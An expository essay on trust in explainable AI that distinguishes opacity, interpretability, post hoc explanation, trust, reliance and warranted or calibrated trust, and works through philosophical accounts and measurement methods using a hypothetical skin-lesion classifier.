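# Trust in explainable AI: reliability, explanation and epistemic transparency

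## What do trust, explanation and opacity mean here?

Explainable AI is research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. Its advocates usually appeal to trust. They argue that a doctor or a judge, for example, should not trust a system that cannot give reasons, and will be able to trust it once it can. Critics answer that people trust aeroplanes and painkillers because of their record, with hardly any idea of how either works, and that an explanation can persuade without being true. Part of this dispute is about words, because "trust", "explanation" and "transparency" each have several senses, and it is easy to shift from one sense to another within an argument.

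### What a trained model is

An ordinary computer program consists of instructions that a programmer wrote, and another programmer can read them to find out why the program did what it did. To make a trained model, developers instead start with a long mathematical formula containing a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set to more or less random values. In a model that sorts photographs, the formula takes in the brightness of every pixel, multiplies and adds these values through a series of layers, and produces a score for each label. The developers run it on photographs whose correct labels they know. After each batch, a training program measures how far the scores were from the correct labels and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of rounds, the errors are few and the developers stop, keeping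 the formula with its final numbers as the model.

Nobody chose those numbers individually or wrote down what each one is for. A developer can see that a certain parameter is −0.037, but the number means nothing alone because it affects a score only together with millions of others. It may matter a great deal for one photograph and hardly at all for the next. The makers of large language models are in the same position. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report from Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, adds that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often hard to predict "even for developers".

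In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons (the single computing units of a network) in models of up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, and had earlier helped to establish the opposing view that networks are tangled. Famous evidence for that view came from a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars, so the network seemed to have packed unrelated jobs into one unit. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the debate (2026). In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner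 workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

Cammarata offers the essay as a working hypothesis, and it may be right. But the dispute is about what specialists can find out with months of work and good tools. A doctor with ten minutes to assess a photograph is in a different position, and any useful definition of opacity has to account for that difference.

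### Opaque to whom, and when

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the elements that matter to whether the result is justified. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader may regard a certain step as a real part of the justification while another finds it so trivial that the proof could do without it.

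On this definition, a model is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The same classifier can be much more opaque to the doctor who uses it than to the engineer who built it, and a new research tool may make it less opaque to the engineer next year without changing anything for the doctor. Ignorance of a single relevant element is enough for opacity. By that standard, most of medicine is opaque to most patients, and a fair amount of it to their doctors, so opacity to the user can hardly be a sufficient reason to reject a process's results. Much depends on what counts as relevant, which Humphreys allows to vary with the kind of process. He notes that an old question about scientific instruments has the same form, namely whether users must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate.

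Humphreys adds a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computational science is essentially opaque to human beings, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to work through. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, by the philosopher Juan Manuel Durán, quotes an earlier book in which Humphreys traced the whole problem to speed. On that earlier view, a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step.

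That seems doubtful for trained models, for a reason found in Humphreys's own 2009 paper. He cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer able to follow every molecule in a glass of water would produce only a mountain of tape, in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Similarly, the doctor could watch a classifier perform each multiplication in slow motion and still have no idea which of them, taken together, amount to "the border of this mole is irregular". Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the person's limits at all, whether in skill, good practice or human nature. If that is correct, better training for users will not remove it.

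### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Developers can respond to opacity by building a model that a person can follow. The standard example is a short decision tree: if the mole is wider than six millimetres, look at the border; if the border is irregular, refer the patient. Anyone can work through the tree by hand, using the same steps that produce the model's output.

The other response is to keep the opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards, usually with a second method. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on inputs close to a single case. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can list "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Strictly, the list describes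 the simple model, although it looks like the system's own reasoning. The explanation's *faithfulness* is how well it also describes the original model.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, present this as a dilemma. If the second model matched the first completely, people could read the second, and the first would no longer be a black box. Since the first is still a black box, either the explanation is unfaithful somewhere or nobody knows how faithful it is. The argument is strongest against explanations of a whole model, because an explanation of a single output could be accurate without covering anything else the model does.

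Research like Cammarata's fits neither description neatly, because it starts after training, as post hoc methods do, but studies the parts of the original network. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes such work as looking at the wiring inside a model instead of testing what the model does.

Researchers use the key terms inconsistently. Afroogh and colleagues complain that some authors treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, others distinguish them, and a few write of "interpretable explanations" or even "explainable interpretations". Durán and Pozzi point out that "transparency" can refer to a company's readiness to share information as well as to knowledge of an algorithm's inner workings. Here, *interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and a *post hoc explanation* is an account of an output given after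 the fact. "Explainable AI" is only the name of the field. "Transparency" is too vague to use without a qualifier. *Epistemic* transparency concerns what a person knows that bears on whether to believe an output, and philosophers disagree about how much of that knowledge a user needs.

### The doctor and the bus

A woman takes a bus to see her doctor. The bus came on time on nineteen of the last twenty weekday mornings. That is its *reliability*, or how often it is right over a stated range of cases, which here doesn't include Sundays or snow. When she leaves home at 8:10 to catch the 8:15 bus, she relies on it. *Reliance* is acting on something, whatever one's attitude to it, so she can rely on the bus even if she has some doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts the philosopher Richard Holton's account, in which a person relies on an event just by planning around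 the supposition that it will happen.

A patient relies on her doctor for a correct diagnosis, but she also expects the doctor to act in her interest. If she learned that the doctor had chosen her medicine to earn a commission, she would feel betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier used this reaction to distinguish trust from mere reliance. Someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed them. *Trust* is an attitude of one party towards another, and most philosophers think it consists of reliance and something more. They disagree about what else it requires and whether a machine can ever be a proper object of trust. Trust also concerns particular matters, so the patient can trust her doctor to prescribe medicine without having any view about the doctor's ability to repair a car.

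*Trustworthiness* belongs to the one who is trusted. A doctor's trustworthiness consists of the properties that make trust in the doctor deserved, such as competence and good intentions. For an AI system, it may include properties of the people behind the system.

Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know she was unqualified. Conversely, prejudice about a speaker's race or sex can lead people to doubt someone who is honest and knows the subject. A campaign that merely raised trust in doctors could have led more patients to trust Alemi, and efforts merely to raise trust in AI could likewise lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. The aim should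 be *warranted* trust, which a person holds because the other party is trustworthy. If a patient trusts an excellent doctor only because of the white coat, that trust is unwarranted and is well placed only by luck.

The use of "reliance" varies too. Durán and Pozzi stretch it to include the grounds for thinking that an algorithm's outputs are scientifically valid. It is clearer to distinguish relying on a system from the system's record of reliability, because people rely on unreliable systems and refuse to rely on reliable ones.

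### How explanation became tied to trust

The demand that AI systems explain themselves predates the present models. Early AI programs drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps as the basis of an explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US military, reports that these symbolic systems were expensive to build and broke down in the complexity of the real world. Machine learning worked much better, but it left no readable trace. DARPA saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end, and it offered to fund work across the whole range.

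DARPA's stated goal was that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, not that they should trust them as much as possible. In the document's example, an intelligence analyst receives a recommendation from an algorithm and must decide whether to follow it up. The analyst wants *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. DARPA expected explainable systems to help by giving the reasons for individual decisions, and also by conveying a system's overall strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. Users can have one of these kinds of information without the others. The analyst could learn something about a system's strengths and weaknesses from a table of error rates without seeing any decision explained, or could understand one decision clearly without knowing how often the system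 fails. The programme called all of this explanation, and much of the later argument consists of distinguishing the different kinds.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, pushed in the same direction. Afroogh and colleagues read it as establishing a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions. In their account, this made explainable AI a compliance matter for companies and shaped academic research around the world. But they cite an analysis of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021 and conclude that most such systems do not give users the kind of understanding that could support trust.

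The worry that started this debate was reasonable. Durán mentions a well-known classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had come to rely on the snow in the background of the pictures. A user who saw only correct answers would not have suspected this.

### One patient

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a classifier to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. The developers tested it on 1,000 images that they had kept out of the training and whose true diagnoses they knew, and it was right 900 times. A doctor now photographs a dark patch on a patient's forearm, and the classifier labels it benign. If the label is wrong and the doctor accepts it, the patient goes home with an untreated cancer. If the label is right and the doctor overrules it, the patient has an unnecessary biopsy.

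The doctor knows that the classifier was right on 90% of the test images, but that figure doesn't show whether this patient's skin resembles the skin in those images or whether the 100 errors cluster in lesions like this one. How the classifier gets from pixels to verdict is opaque to the doctor, and would remain so even if the company sent every parameter. The company could supply a post hoc explanation, perhaps a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that counted most towards the verdict, but the doctor would then also have to worry about whether the overlay was faithful. Or it could supply information relevant to this patient that the doctor can check, for example that the test set contained very few lesions on skin as dark as this patient's. Which of these should the doctor's trust in the verdict depend on?

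## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Asking what the doctor's trust in the classifier should depend on assumes that a doctor can trust a classifier at all. Many philosophers think that people can rely on AI systems but can trust only other people, or perhaps groups of people such as hospitals. If they are right, no explanation could make a doctor's trust in the classifier appropriate, and the company that built it can at best earn trust for itself. Whether they are right depends on what trust adds to reliance, which Durán and Pozzi call an "extra factor". Accounts of trust differ mainly over what this factor is.

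### What trust adds to reliance

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), Hatherley compares two men. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do the same next week. Brendan has a chronic illness, and when his pain gets worse he goes to the GP who has looked after him for fifteen years, confident that she will help. Both men plan around good evidence of how someone will behave, but hardly anyone would say that Stan trusts Jane. If she stays at home with a cold, he has no complaint against her, whereas Brendan could fairly complain about a GP who didn't bother to examine him.

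Annette Baier's test of betrayal draws the same distinction, since Brendan's GP could betray him but Jane could at most disappoint Stan. Durán and Pozzi add that people may demand an explanation or an apology from someone who has broken their trust, which nobody would demand from a lamp.

Baier thought the extra factor was goodwill. Brendan relies on his GP's goodwill towards him, not only on her habits or her fear of a lawsuit. The philosopher Karen Jones developed the idea. She held that trusting someone means being optimistic about her goodwill and expecting her to be moved directly by the thought that you are counting on her. This account fits trust in friends better than trust in professionals. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism, without expecting any goodwill. A patient may know that his surgeon can't stand him but will still operate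 with complete care.

Katherine Hawley's account handles the surgeon's case better. For Hawley, to trust someone is to take her to have a commitment to do something and to rely on her to meet it. The surgeon has such a commitment, whatever she feels, and Jane never had one to Stan. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, regards the account's treatment of distrust as one of Hawley's main contributions. To distrust someone is to think that she has a commitment but decline to rely on her to meet it. Neither attitude fits where there is no commitment, so a man who doesn't expect his neighbour to cook his dinner doesn't therefore distrust the neighbour.

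Russell Hardin held that trust depends on the trusted person's motives. On his view, I trust you when I expect you to act in a certain way and believe you will do so because you take my interests into account as mine. My interests are then "encapsulated" in yours. Hatherley quotes Hardin as writing that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, although he might come to rely on it heavily.

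### The argument that trust in AI is a category mistake

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests that proposal against five components of trust. The first three are that if A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B doesn't. AI can satisfy these three, since a passenger in a self-driving car can be confident in the car, have good grounds for thinking it competent, and be very vulnerable if it fails. The other two are that A may feel betrayed if B fails, and that A believes B acts from a suitable motive, which may be goodwill towards A or a sense of what B ought to do. Ryan holds that AI fails these two because it has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility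 for what it does.

Hatherley reaches the same conclusion from medicine. If a system misdiagnosed a patient who then died an avoidable death, he argues, it would be misguided to blame the system, and people would hold the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible. Trusting a doctor puts an obligation on the doctor, but trusting an AI system would put one on "seemingly anyone but the AI system". Hatherley is supremely confident that the sun will rise in the east tomorrow, but says he doesn't trust it to do so in any familiar sense. He thinks confidence in an AI system is similar.

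Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reduce these arguments to a common pattern. Only something with the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations can be trustworthy, and AI systems have none of these, so no AI system can be trustworthy. On this argument AI isn't *un*trustworthy either, because calling a classifier trustworthy or untrustworthy would be a category mistake, like giving a colour to a number. By contrast, it makes sense to ask whether to trust a swindler, who is untrustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

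Ryan and Hatherley both prefer to speak of "reliable AI". Ryan fears that talk of trust encourages people to see human qualities in machines and helps companies shift responsibility onto their products. Hatherley worries about patients. A doctor who uses a stethoscope still makes the diagnosis, but if a classifier becomes more accurate than the doctor, the doctor will have an obligation to defer to it, and the patient will then depend on something that cannot care what happens to her. Hatherley supports this prediction with argument, without data from patients.

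The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must also reject a premise. The premise that AI systems have no motives is easy to grant for a lesion classifier, and Ryan restricts the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, setting general AI aside as speculative. The premise is less obviously true of general-purpose models that hold conversations and carry out long tasks. Most defenders of trust in AI still don't dispute it, and instead question why trust should require a motive.

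### Accounts that allow trust in a machine

Rational-choice accounts don't require the trusted party to have any particular motive. They hold that you trust someone or something when you estimate how likely it is to do what you expect, weigh what you could gain or lose by relying on it, and decide that relying on it is worthwhile. The other party's motives matter at most as evidence of what it will do. A doctor can easily trust the classifier in this sense, by considering its test record alongside the harm that false positives and false negatives would cause.

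But Stan did the same calculation about Jane, so an account that counts his attitude as trust fails to explain how trust differs from reliance. Durán and Pozzi report this objection from the philosopher Philip Nickel and colleagues, who argue that rational choice cannot account for the blame and betrayal that are appropriate when someone breaks real trust. Ryan agrees, and concludes that "rational trust" is just reliance. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues try to repair the account by adding that the trusting person relies without monitoring. The objection seems fair as a criticism of the word "trust". It matters less for the doctor, who has to decide whether to act on the label "benign" and would still find a sound theory of when to rely on something useful.

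A bolder answer is that trust in objects is real trust, and that philosophers have missed it by looking only at people. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) starts from cases such as a climber's rope and the ground underfoot. A walker crosses a pavement without thinking about the ground, but tests every step in a muddy field full of gopher holes. Nguyen says that she trusts the pavement and distrusts the field, although she relies on both to hold her full weight.

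A person who trusts something to do a job is disposed both to accept immediately that it will do it and to deflect questions about whether she should. A strong enough reason can still make her question it, so trust can survive an occasional doubt. Nguyen lost this kind of trust after a head-on collision with a driver who had swerved across a country road. Nguyen still relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but could no longer drive without wondering about them. Novice climbers have to gain this trust. They may know that modern ropes hardly ever break and still be unable to stop worrying, so one training method has them jump off the wall repeatedly until they get bored.

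Nguyen also has an answer to Baier's test. People do speak of betrayal by objects, most readily when the objects have become part of how they act. Someone whose bookshelf collapses is annoyed, but she reacts much more sharply when her car's steering or her own memory fails, because she had treated it as part of herself. Nguyen doesn't claim that this is the same as betrayal by a friend, and offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the kind Baier described. On this account, a doctor trusts the classifier if, after using it for a year, she reads its label the way she reads a thermometer.

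Viehoff uses an old example of Baier's to show the main difficulty with Nguyen's account. The people of Königsberg supposedly timed part of their day by the philosopher Immanuel Kant's punctual walks, and Baier's followers take this as reliance without trust. But once the townspeople stopped wondering whether Kant would appear, Nguyen's account would have them trusting him, although Kant had promised them nothing. The account also seems to exclude some cases of trust, since a person can apparently trust someone and still check how she is doing. Nguyen accepts that trusting other people's reasoning without question leaves us "terrifyingly vulnerable", and thinks that beings with limited attention have no alternative. That may be so, but a doctor who no longer questions the classifier is also badly placed to notice that it was trained on few images of lesions on skin like this patient's.

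Durán and Pozzi describe a 2022 account by Georg Starke and colleagues, who accept that trust needs an agent and argue that an AI system is one in a minimal sense. They borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a Berlin door key that cannot be removed from the lock until its user has locked the door. Because the key helps to enforce a rule, Starke and colleagues treat it as a participant rather than a mere object. If a key can be an agent in this weak sense, they think it is not far-fetched to say the same of an AI system. On their account, a user can consider the system's reliability, its competence and, in a similarly weak sense, its intentions. Discriminatory results give the user less reason to trust those intentions, while high interpretability gives good reason to trust them. Chen (2021) defends a similar position, that AI systems derive a form of intentionality from the people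 who deliberately make them.

Durán and Pozzi object that such minimal agency doesn't make a system responsible for anything, and responsibility was what seemed to be missing. If even a key meets the standard for agency, then so does almost any tool with a purpose, and people would count as trusting turnstiles and seat-belt alarms. The link with interpretability is also weaker than Starke and colleagues suggest. Doctors who could interpret a model perfectly might find that it was responding to the ruler in the photograph instead of the mole, which would give them strong reason not to trust it.

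### Trusting people through a machine

In Nickel's own account, trusting an AI system includes moral expectations of the people who make it. A doctor trusts a system when she gives it some of her discretion over a matter of value, expecting both that it will work and that it ought to. Nickel's example is a system that estimates how likely a patient is to need intensive care after surgery. Hospital staff who let it settle a question they used to settle themselves have given it limited authority. The system's designers and developers, not the system, have a moral obligation to ensure that it works as it should and respects values such as fairness. In Nickel's phrase, doctors trust these people "through the AI application".

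Unlike the classifier's test record, this account captures the fact that a doctor is entitled to expect a medical product to do its job and to hold someone responsible if it does not. But it leaves unclear whom or what the doctor trusts. Durán and Pozzi suggest that if the developers carry the obligation and the blame, the doctor may simply be trusting the developers. Viehoff makes the same point about betrayal, arguing that if you feel betrayed by the engineer who designed your phone, you were trusting the engineer.

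The philosopher Margit Sutrop accepts that result. On her reductive account, talk of trust in AI is really about trust in the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, take much the same view and add that trust involves answerability, meaning that a trusted person must be ready to justify her conduct when asked. An AI system can malfunction and disappoint its users, but it has no conduct to answer for, so they would keep "reliable" for the system and "trust" for the people behind it. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, likewise recommends making the whole social and technical setting of AI trustworthy, not only the system itself.

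Durán and Pozzi object to the reductive account on the grounds that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do. This doesn't seem decisive, because a hospital can answer for an error that nobody in it foresaw, for instance by compensating the patient and finding out what went wrong. Nguyen's objection is stronger. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope gains little from knowing that the manufacturer is honest, because the decision depends on what has happened to this rope. Similarly, a doctor may fully trust the company that made the classifier and still not know whether to accept its verdict on this patient. Trusting the developers can help the doctor know who will put things right after a mistake, but the patient also needs the doctor to avoid making one.

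### Is "trustworthy AI" worth keeping?

Zanotti and colleagues think the debate has reached a stalemate, because each side tests its account against cases that the other side would describe differently. They propose starting instead from the purpose of the notion of trustworthy AI, which in their view is to cover ethical matters that a measure of performance leaves out. The Commission's expert group based the notion on four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and turned these into seven practical requirements. One requirement, technical robustness and safety, includes accuracy and resilience to attack. The others include human oversight, privacy and accountability.

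Their example is software for detecting skin cancer. In tests, such systems have matched or beaten human specialists. Yet some have performed significantly worse on dark skin, and doctors cannot reconstruct how they reach a diagnosis or easily say who is responsible for a wrong one. Zanotti and colleagues therefore distinguish trust between people from trust in AI, though the two have a common core. In both, the person who trusts is vulnerable and at risk, and the trusted party must be reliable, but reliability is not enough. Trust in a person also requires goodwill or moral obligation, while trust in a system requires things like fairness and respect for autonomy.

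The proposal avoids the charge of conceptual nonsense because it never attributes a motive to a machine. Its weak point is the claim that reliability cannot capture these matters. A classifier that does badly on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, whatever its overall score. Reliability does not cover whether anyone thought to collect enough images of such patients, whether a doctor reviews the output, or who is liable for a mistake. Those are important, but they are largely facts about people, and defenders of the reductive account could include them in their own view.

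Viehoff also asks which concept of trust it would be best to have. A good concept should separate trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and support cooperation, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and account for distrust. Viehoff compares accounts that reserve trust for agents with accounts that extend it to objects, and finds neither clearly better. Agent-only accounts deal better with the case of Kant's neighbours, while the wider accounts are better at distinguishing a tool that someone has built into her working life from one that she merely uses. Either concept is usable as long as everyone knows which one they are using.

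Ryan and others fear that people will apply the word "trust" to machines in the wide sense while keeping the warm associations of the narrow one. Viehoff doubts that this happens as often as critics suppose, and cites a study by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who judged AI agents by their trustworthiness were no more inclined to hold them fully responsible. His more original reply is that if a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, nobody can distrust it either, and users can only decide not to rely on it. Viehoff thinks this is a serious loss when large companies, whose aims may differ from those of users, introduce systems that people are more or less forced to use. Distrust carries anger and suspicion, which may pressure designers to improve.

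The argument is strongest for people who have no choice. Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use the lesion classifier. A doctor who checks every verdict against her own judgement, and expects to find mistakes, still relies on it to some extent, but it is natural to say that she distrusts it. Ryan could answer that she distrusts the company, but she may think the company honest and competent and be wary only of this model on certain patients. Ryan could also say that she relies on the classifier warily, which is accurate but less forceful. Viehoff admits that the balance between useful suspicion of bad systems and misplaced trust in others is partly an empirical question. In a footnote, he mentions recent evidence that laypeople may be more willing to trust an untrustworthy AI than an untrustworthy human. If that evidence holds up, it supports Ryan's caution.

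### What each account would ask of the classifier

The table shows what would have to be true for the doctor to trust the lesion classifier, or the people behind it, and whether an explanation of the classifier's outputs could help.

| Account | What it would require | Could an explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | The classifier wishes the patient or the doctor well | No |
| Commitment | The classifier has a commitment to diagnose correctly | No |
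| Motives | The classifier takes the user's interests into account because they are the user's | No |
| Rational choice | The classifier is likely enough to be right, given the stakes | Yes, as evidence of when it is likely to fail |
| Unquestioning attitude | The doctor has stopped asking whether the classifier will work | While the doctor is making up her mind; after that it may unsettle her |
| Minimal agency | The classifier is reliable and competent, and serves acceptable aims | Yes, by showing what it responds to |
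| Discretionary authority | The classifier does what it ought to do, and its makers answer for it | Partly, by exposing a failure to serve its purpose |
| Reductive | The people behind the classifier are competent and answerable | Indirectly, by helping others to question them |
| A separate notion of trust in AI | The classifier is reliable, fair and reasonably transparent, under human oversight | Yes, since transparency is itself a requirement |

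An explanation can't give an AI system a motive it lacks. A coloured overlay may show the doctor which part of the photograph raised the score, but it doesn't make the classifier care about the patient. Explaining an output, however accurately, is also different from accepting responsibility for it. When Tropmann-Frick and colleagues say that a trusted person must be able to justify her conduct, they mean that she accepts responsibility for it before others. A developer does this when she tells the hospital why the test set contained so few patients with dark skin.

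When an explanation can help, it serves as evidence. It therefore has to be faithful, and it has to be weighed against other evidence, such as the classifier's error rate on skin like this patient's.

Nguyen's account implies that explaining an AI system's verdicts can hinder trust in it. Evidence of how a system works can help a person decide to trust it, just as a climber may read about the strength of ropes. But trust in Nguyen's sense begins when the person stops looking at the evidence. An explanation attached to every verdict prompts the doctor to consider, each time, whether the verdict is sound. A careful hospital may want exactly that, but it would tend to keep the doctor from trusting the classifier in this sense. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues argue similarly that trust in people is warranted only with some knowledge of the other party, but that full transparency would leave no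 uncertainty for trust to deal with, only a calculation of risk.

Durán and Pozzi observe that every position that allows trust in AI also requires some form of reliability. A classifier that was wrong a third of the time would not qualify for trust under any of these positions, however well it explained its verdicts.

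## When is trust in an AI system warranted, and how is it measured?

People can trust a machine more or less than it deserves. Engineers knew both problems from autopilots and factory controllers long before the present AI systems. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. It also mentions paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Researchers call the first kind of failure *misuse* and the second *disuse*.

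Lee and See trace both failures partly to trust that doesn't match what the machine can do. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Because the definition requires no goodwill or commitment from the machine, many philosophers would say it describes something less than trust. But experimenters can measure this attitude, and much later research on trust in AI starts from Lee and See's definition.

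### Calibrated trust

Lee and See draw a graph with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust is *calibrated* when it lies on the diagonal, where the two match. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse. Trust below it is what they call distrust, which may lead to disuse.

Trust can be about right on average and still be faulty. It has poor *resolution* if large differences in capability hardly affect it, as when a doctor trusts a classifier that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. It has poor *specificity* if it doesn't reflect how well the machine does different parts of its job. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 images used to test the lesion classifier showed dark skin, and that it was right on 24 of those and on 876 of the other 960, for an overall score of 90%. A doctor who expects it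 to be right nine times in ten for every patient has calibrated trust on average, but she badly overtrusts it for patients with dark skin, for whom it is right only six times in ten.

The diagonal also assumes that trust and capability are measured in the same units. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and nobody can say whether a score of 5.5 out of 7 is too much trust in a classifier that is right 90% of the time. Researchers can more easily test whether trust falls when capability falls.

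### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trusting an AI model always means trusting it to do some particular thing, which they call a *contract*. They build on Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment. The contract may be to give correct answers, to protect privacy or to treat patients of different races equally well. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it can't. The model doesn't need motives to be trusted or trustworthy. Jacovi and Miller treat trust in its developers separately, as trust between people.

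Even trust that a model is correct needs a precise definition. A credit-scoring model might be right only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another, a loan officer can anticipate when it will be right, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the pattern of its successes and failures, not on its general performance. A table of error rates for each group would also show this pattern, so the example supports giving users the pattern more than it supports giving them explanations.

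On this account, trust requires risk. The user must see a bad outcome as possible and undesirable, and must depend on the model to some extent. Many experiments don't meet this condition because they ask people whether they trust a model on a task that is trivial or that they could easily do themselves. Jacovi and Miller looked at a collection of language datasets used to study interpretability, and judged that only two or three of its tasks were laborious and serious enough for a question about trust to mean much.

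### What makes trust warranted

Jacovi and Miller define trust in a model as *warranted* only if a change in the model's trustworthiness could change the trust. They call trust based on a model's attractive interface unwarranted, like a patient's trust in a white coat. This applies even when the model is good, as it often will be, because well-funded developers tend to produce both good models and attractive interfaces.

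They note that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but their definition requires more than a match between trust and trustworthiness. A doctor might trust a classifier because she likes its interface, and happen to trust it exactly as much as it deserves. Her trust is calibrated but not warranted by their definition, because it would stay the same if an update made the classifier worse.

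The definition suggests an experiment. Researchers measure people's trust in a model, change how good the model is, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. This method requires that users have some way to learn that the model has changed. If a doctor trusts a classifier because of its published test results, and the researchers secretly damage it, her trust will stay the same. This does not make her trust unwarranted, since worse test results would have changed her mind. To measure this kind of trust, the researchers would have to repeat the test and show her the new results.

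Warranted trust can come from two kinds of evidence. The first is the model's reasoning, which can support *intrinsic* trust. The user must understand how the model actually reaches its outputs and find that this agrees with her prior ideas of good reasoning. Jacovi and Miller compare it to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. A simple model is not enough, because a layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert task without knowing whether the steps are sensible. The user's prior ideas can be modest, though. A doctor who knows only that a ruler in the photograph should not affect the diagnosis can use an explanation to check whether it does.

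*Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be a set of test cases, results from actual use or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model. Jacovi and Miller describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only to the extent that the evaluation measures the right contract and its cases match those the user will face.

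### What people say and what they do

To measure trust, researchers can ask people about it or watch how they behave. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". The second statement is about something like goodwill, but the score combines it with answers about reliable support.

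Behaviour measures record what people do with an AI's advice. The simplest are how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's, and how often she changes her answer after seeing the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moves towards the AI's figure, as a fraction of the initial gap. If she guesses that a flat costs €200,000, sees the AI's estimate of €240,000 and settles on €210,000, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25.

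In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) show how easily trust is confused with reliance. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers reported that explanations increased trust, which they measured by how often people followed the AI. In another, about an algorithm for university admissions, the researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and found that explanations didn't affect it. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that this confusion may be one reason why research on transparency and trust is inconclusive.

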